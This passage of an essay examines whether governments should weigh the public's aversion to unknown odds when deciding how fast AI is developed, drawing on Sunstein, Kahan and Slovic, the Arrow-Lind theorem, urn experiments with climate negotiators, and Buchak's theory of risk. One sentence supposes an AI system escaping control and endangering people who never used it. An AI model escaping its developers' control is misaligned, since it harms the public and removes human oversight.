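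Another group could be told that half the experts put the odds at 0% and the other half at 4%, which is closer to how people hear about AI. They may find this disagreement more worrying than a range that all the experts accept, or they may conclude that nobody knows anything and stop listening. The researchers could also repeat the test with a disaster that has about a 50% chance of happening. If people respond as they did in the earlier experiments, unknown odds should then *reduce* support for slowing AI.

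The effect could easily be small, since so many people in Kocher and colleagues' experiment were close to neutral. If 64% of group A wanted slower AI and 69% of group B did, researchers would need about 1,400 people in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. They wouldn't have to put real money at stake. Dimmock and colleagues cite evidence that using imaginary instead of real money changes people's choices about gains, but not about losses.

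## Should policy follow the public's attitude to unknown odds?

Even if that experiment found that many people would support slower AI only because the odds are unknown, a government would still have to decide whether to act on that attitude. People are free to refuse bets with their own money, but a government chooses for everyone, including those who feel differently.

### Values or blunders?

In *Laws of Fear*, Sunstein wanted to leave much of risk regulation to experts who compare costs and benefits and don't have to please the public. The book started an argument in the Harvard Law Review, where Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, reviewed it with Slovic, Donald Braman and John Gastil. In *Secret Ambition of Cass Sunstein*, a blog post published before the review, Kahan (2005) called Sunstein's picture of the public the "irrational weigher model", in which people try to weigh risks against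 benefits but make predictable mistakes.

Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2006), in their review *Fear of Democracy*, thought this left out culture. They argued that people tend to form factual beliefs about a danger that fit their view of the activity behind it, which they call cultural cognition. Someone who admires private enterprise may find it hard to believe that a profitable factory is poisoning a river, while someone who resents big companies may believe it on thin evidence. Since such beliefs express values, they did not want lawmakers to treat them as simple mistakes. They wanted procedures that would make regulation both rational and respectful of different worldviews. They conceded that leaving decisions to experts might at least avoid a divisive fight over whose worldview the law endorses.

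Sunstein (2006), in *Misfearing*, replied that cultural cognition is itself a product of bounded rationality, the limits and shortcuts of ordinary thinking. People pick up many of their fears from those around them, but whether a factory has poisoned a river doesn't depend on what anyone thinks of the factory. He thought a democracy should respond to its citizens' values but not to their mistakes. Kahan and Slovic (2006), in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, answered that a genuine commitment to democracy forbids simply dismissing what the public believes, and that worldviews influence experts' assessments too.

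Sunstein has the better argument about rivers, because somebody can test the water, but his argument is harder to apply to AI. An expert needs good grounds for a different figure before calling a citizen's 15% estimate of the chance of extinction a blunder, and nobody has such grounds.

Ambiguity aversion doesn't quite fit this dispute, because it is a dislike of unknown odds, not a belief about AI. Two people can agree on everything that is known about the danger and differ only in how much they mind not knowing the rest. If this dislike is a taste, both sides should want a government to count it, since Sunstein accepts that values matter. If it is a mistake in reasoning, Sunstein would leave it out. Kahan and his co-authors would have little reason to defend it either, because people also show it when betting on coloured balls, where no one's vision of a good society is at stake.

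The debate over Ellsberg's urns suggests that aversion to unknown odds is probably a taste in some people and a mistake in others. A government could try to tell the two apart by explaining the arguments to a random group of citizens before asking what they want.

### Can a state ignore uncertainty?

Economists have a well-known argument that a government should be neutral about uncertainty even if its citizens are not. In 1970 Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind concluded that "the government should ignore uncertainty in evaluating public investments" (quoted in *The Arrow-Lind Theorem in a Continuum Economy*), because it can spread the risk over so many taxpayers that hardly anyone notices it.

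Suppose a project has an even chance of gaining or losing $1 billion, and everyone consumes $50,000 a year and has a coefficient of relative risk aversion of 2.

- If a million people share the project, each stands to win or lose $1,000. Each would pay $20 to avoid the gamble, so the risk costs them $20 million in total.
- If 100 million people share it, each stands to win or lose $10 and would pay a fifth of a cent to avoid it. The total is now only $200,000.

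With enough people, the total falls towards zero, and the government can look only at the average return.

Foldes and Rees, in *A Note on the Arrow-Lind Theorem* (1977), objected that the theorem's conditions rarely hold. Each person's share has to shrink as the population grows, which doesn't happen with public goods such as clean air, because one person's use leaves no less for others. The project's returns also have to be independent of people's other income. Baumstark and Gollier likewise restrict the argument to projects whose benefits don't rise and fall with the whole economy.

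AI meets neither condition. Its effects on growth and jobs reach the whole economy. A catastrophe that strikes everyone at once is like a public good in reverse, because sharing the risk among more people doesn't reduce it for each person. A 2% chance of dying is as bad for someone in a country of 300 million as for someone in a country of 300,000, and a larger population only means more deaths.

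Even for an ordinary investment, spreading the risk across many people may not remove their dislike of *unknown* odds. Suppose the chance that a project gains money is somewhere between 40% and 60%, and taxpayers follow maxmin expected utility. The lowest expected return is −$200 each if a million people share the project and −$2 each if 100 million do, so the total is −$200 million either way. In the smooth model, the total shrinks as more people share the project, because people in that model hardly mind ambiguity when very little is at stake.

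Arrow and Lind's argument doesn't show that a government should be neutral about the pace of AI, but it doesn't follow that the government should be averse to ambiguity. Someone who accepts Savage's axioms can still want the state to choose a best estimate of *p* and maximise expected utility.

### What climate negotiators prefer

Policymakers may dislike unknown odds themselves. Berger and Bosetti tested this in *Are Policymakers Ambiguity Averse?* by interviewing 80 participants from 49 countries, for about 15 minutes each, at the United Nations climate conference in Paris in December 2015. They use the word "policymaker" broadly. The sample included 43 negotiators, three of whom were heads of delegation, and most of the other participants came from campaign groups and universities.

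Participants could win €50 by guessing the colour of a ball, and one in fifty would play for real money. They compared an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls with three other urns:

| The other urn | Preferred the known urn | Indifferent | Preferred the other urn |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fair coin decides whether all the balls are red or all are black | 30% | 51% | 19% |
| One expert says all the balls are red, another says all are black | 51% | 29% | 20% |
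| 100 balls in an unknown mix | 57.5% | 27.5% | 15% |

The urn with two experts most resembles the situation with AI, though real experts are seldom so certain. The main difference from the coin-toss urn is that nobody knows how likely each expert is to be right. Many more people avoided the two-expert urn than the coin-toss urn.

The results also bear on whether the preference is a mistake. Al-Najjar and Weinstein had relied on Halevy's finding that nearly everyone who could combine probabilities was indifferent to ambiguity. In Paris, 41 people correctly treated the coin-toss urn as equal to the known one, yet 22 of them still preferred the known urn to the unknown mix. Berger and Bosetti found the same among 189 university students, 70% of whom were ambiguity averse. But everyone could choose which colour to bet on, so they could have tossed Raiffa's coin to decide. Nobody can do that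 with AI.

If these 80 people are typical, public policy may already reflect some ambiguity aversion that voters did not choose. An official who dislikes unknown odds when €50 is at stake has no more right to impose that attitude on a country than one who enjoys them.

### Gambling for other people

A climber may do nothing wrong by taking a dangerous route alone, but a guide who leads clients up it without warning them wrongs them, even if they all get down safely. People do impose some risks on others without asking. Every driver might kill a pedestrian, and we accept this partly because the risk is small and partly because most people benefit from cars. That defence is much weaker when a risk is large and its benefits go mostly to the people who impose it.

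Even if a gamble is good for everyone on average, someone has to decide how much weight the bad outcomes get. The philosopher Lara Buchak thinks reasonable people can differ about this even when they know the odds and agree on how good each outcome is. In her theory, a gamble with two outcomes is worth

worst outcome + *r*(chance of the better outcome) × (better outcome − worst outcome)

where the function *r* represents the person's attitude to risk. If *r* leaves the chance unchanged, this is ordinary expected utility. If *r* squares it, an even chance of 0 or 100 is worth 25 instead of 50. In the pace example with a known *p* of 2%, a person who squares the chance values going fast at 56.4 and going slow at 68.9. Her threshold for going slow is about 1.2%, half the usual one.

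In *Taking Risks Behind the Veil of Ignorance* (2017), Buchak argues that someone who chooses for another person should use that person's attitude to risk if he knows it, and otherwise the most cautious reasonable attitude. Suppose a man looks after a neighbour's savings while she is in hospital. He may put his own money into a start-up, but he should keep hers somewhere safe unless he knows that she likes to gamble. She would have a stronger complaint if he lost her savings on a chance she would never have taken than if he kept them safe and the start-up did well.

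Buchak's rule is about attitudes to risk, but the same reasoning seems to apply to attitudes to ambiguity. This would fill a gap in the case for caution, because the defence of ambiguity aversion shows only that a person is permitted to give more weight to the worse probabilities. Under Buchak's rule, anyone choosing for strangers should do so.

The rule depends heavily on which attitudes count as reasonable. If maxmin expected utility with a very wide range of probabilities is reasonable, anyone who chooses for strangers has to act as if the most pessimistic credible expert is right. The rule also doesn't always favour slowing AI. In the reversed pace example, where slowing may bring a separate disaster, a cautious guardian who followed maxmin expected utility might have to go fast.

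Thoma compares the possible answers in *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2023). People who choose for others might be free to use any reasonable attitude to risk, or have to use a particular one, or have to defer to those they choose for. The answer depends partly on whether an attitude to risk is more like a value or a factual belief. A doctor treating an unconscious patient should rely on her own knowledge of the drugs, but on the patient's view of what makes life worth living. She should therefore defer to the patient's dislike of unknown odds if it is more like a value, but needn't if it is more like a belief about the drugs.

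Thoma pointed out in an earlier paper on artificial agents that the answer can also depend on who is really choosing. The owner of a self-driving car cares about the few dangerous moments she will face. The manufacturer is responsible for millions of such moments, so good and bad luck largely cancel out, and it has reason to be close to neutral. A company that makes ordinary AI products can reason like the manufacturer, but not about extinction, because no later cases would make up for the bad one.

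AI developers are in the guide's position. Their customers agree to use a product, but a system that escaped control would also endanger people who had never used it. The developers face the same danger, which is some evidence of sincerity, but a guide doesn't get his clients' permission by risking his own life too. The guide also chose his profession, and people who start AI companies are probably more comfortable than most with unknown odds. Under Buchak's rule, they should set that attitude aside when they choose for everyone else. If they have to defer to the public, they can't learn its attitude to unknown odds from the polls alone.

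A government can defer to people's attitudes without deferring to their estimates. It could ask researchers what range of *p* the evidence supports and ask citizens how cautious to be within that range. The division isn't perfect, because experts' values may influence the range they consider reasonable, as Kahan and Slovic would expect. But it would still be better than letting a company decide both the range and the level of caution.

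### Citizens who want different things

A guardian can try to find out what a single ward wants, but a government acts for millions of people who all have to live with the same pace of AI. About a third of the Americans in the AP-NORC poll did not call the present pace too fast. A majority can make laws that bind a minority, but that doesn't mean the minority has consented.

If everyone could veto gambles that affect them, the most cautious person would decide for all. But slowing AI is also a gamble for some people, who could veto it.

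Someone who is seriously ill may have excellent reasons to want speed. Suppose a woman has a 10% chance of surviving the next five years, and fast AI would raise this to 40% by bringing a treatment in time, unless AI is dangerous, in which case it kills everyone within those years. Suppose also that slow AI is perfectly safe but comes too late for her. If she cares only about surviving, going fast is better as long as

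(1 − *p*) × 40% > 10%

which is true for any *p* below 75%. Ambiguity aversion doesn't change her mind. If *p* could be anything up to 20%, going fast still gives her at least a 32% chance. A healthy woman of thirty, who will almost certainly survive those five years anyway, would be accepting the same danger for very little. The patient might still prefer the slow pace if she has children.

*Valuing mortality risk in the time of covid-19* (Hammitt, 2020) shows that the standard economic model also predicts such differences. If a person's chance of surviving the year falls from 99% to 50%, the amount she would pay for a small improvement can nearly double, because she may not live to spend the money. But willingness to pay also rises with wealth, so a government that added up these amounts would give more weight to rich patients than to poor ones.

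The conflict is smaller if a government can speed up medical uses of AI while it slows the most dangerous research. If it can't, the patient's claim is strong. Patients like her are a small part of the population at any one time, but most people will eventually be in her position.

Countries differ too, and a vote in one doesn't settle the matter for the others. If the United States develops AI quickly, Australians face much the same danger of extinction as Americans without having voted for the government that allowed it. If it slows down, patients elsewhere wait longer for treatments, also without a vote. An international agreement would give more of these people a say, though only through governments that may not share their attitudes. In Paris, Berger and Bosetti found that country of origin affected how people dealt with the coin-toss urn but not how they felt about ambiguity, though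 a sample of 80 people from 49 countries is too small to show that nations agree.

### Putting the attitude into a cost-benefit analysis

If a government decides that ambiguity aversion deserves some weight, its economists usually start from the value of a statistical life, which measures how much people will pay for a small reduction in their chance of dying. Jones used a value of $10 million, which means a person would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death.

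Treich (2010), in *The value of a statistical life under ambiguity aversion*, calculated how this value changes when people don't know their chance of dying and dislike not knowing it. It rises if extra money is worth more to a person alive than dead. An ambiguity-averse person acts as if her chance of dying were higher than her best estimate, and someone more likely to die has less reason to save her money. Economists call this the "dead anyway" effect. It is usually small, and Treich concluded that it can't justify the large extra sums that governments seem to spend on environmental dangers with unknown odds.

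That result concerns a reduction of known size. Slowing AI is different, because it prevents much more harm if the danger is large than if it is small. Suppose a person's chance of being killed by AI this year is either 0.02% or 0.18%, and she finds the two equally likely, so that her average is 0.1%. Suppose also that a life is worth $10 million at that average and that money is worth nothing to the dead. The smooth model then gives these amounts that she would pay:

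| What the policy does | Without ambiguity aversion | With extreme ambiguity aversion |
|---|---|---|
| Lowers her risk by exactly 1 in 10,000 | $1,000 | $1,001 |
| Removes a tenth of her risk, whatever it is | $1,000 | $1,801 |

Ambiguity aversion adds $801 to the value of the policy that removes a tenth of her risk but only $1 to the value of the other, though both lower her risk by the same amount on average. The first policy helps most when the higher estimate of her risk is right, which is when an ambiguity-averse person most wants help. So a small "dead anyway" effect doesn't justify leaving ambiguity aversion out of a decision about the pace of AI.

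Economists couldn't raise the value of a statistical life by a fixed percentage whenever experts disagree more. In *The value of a statistical life under changes in ambiguity*, Bleichrodt, Courbage and Rey (2019) showed that for an ambiguity-averse person, this value always rises when known odds become unknown, but may fall when unknown odds become even less certain. Whether it falls depends on how the possible probabilities are spread around their average, so economists need to know more than the width of the range.

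A policy that followed the public's aversion to ambiguity would also have to account for ambiguity about what a slowdown gives up. KeAi's *Multiple climate ambiguities and optimal carbon emission abatement decisions* (2025) describes a climate model in which aversion to ambiguity about the damage from warming raises the optimal level of emission cuts, while aversion to ambiguity about the cost of those cuts lowers it. Similarly, if nobody knows how many cures or how much growth slower AI development would sacrifice, an ambiguity-averse government should worry about that too.

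Multiplying $10 million by the change in risk works much better for small reductions, such as those from a new safety test, than for a choice between survival and extinction. A 20% chance of extinction gives $2 million per person, which hardly anybody could pay. Hammitt calculates that, on the standard model, a person with $60,000 would pay more than $48,000 to eliminate a 1% chance of dying within the year. He finds this implausible because it would leave her almost nothing to live on. He also thinks people may put a higher value on avoiding deaths that are dreaded, catastrophic or of unknown probability. An agency that had already raised its $10 million figure to reflect this would count people's dislike of unknown odds twice if it also applied the smooth model.

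The economists would help most by publishing the degree of ambiguity aversion at which their recommendation changes. In the smooth example it was about 0.008. Someone with that degree of aversion would value a policy at about 40 instead of 50 if experts were evenly split between valuing it at 0 and at 100. Most citizens will never look at the function φ, but they can say whether they would accept a certain 40 in place of that policy, and a legislature can debate their answers in public.
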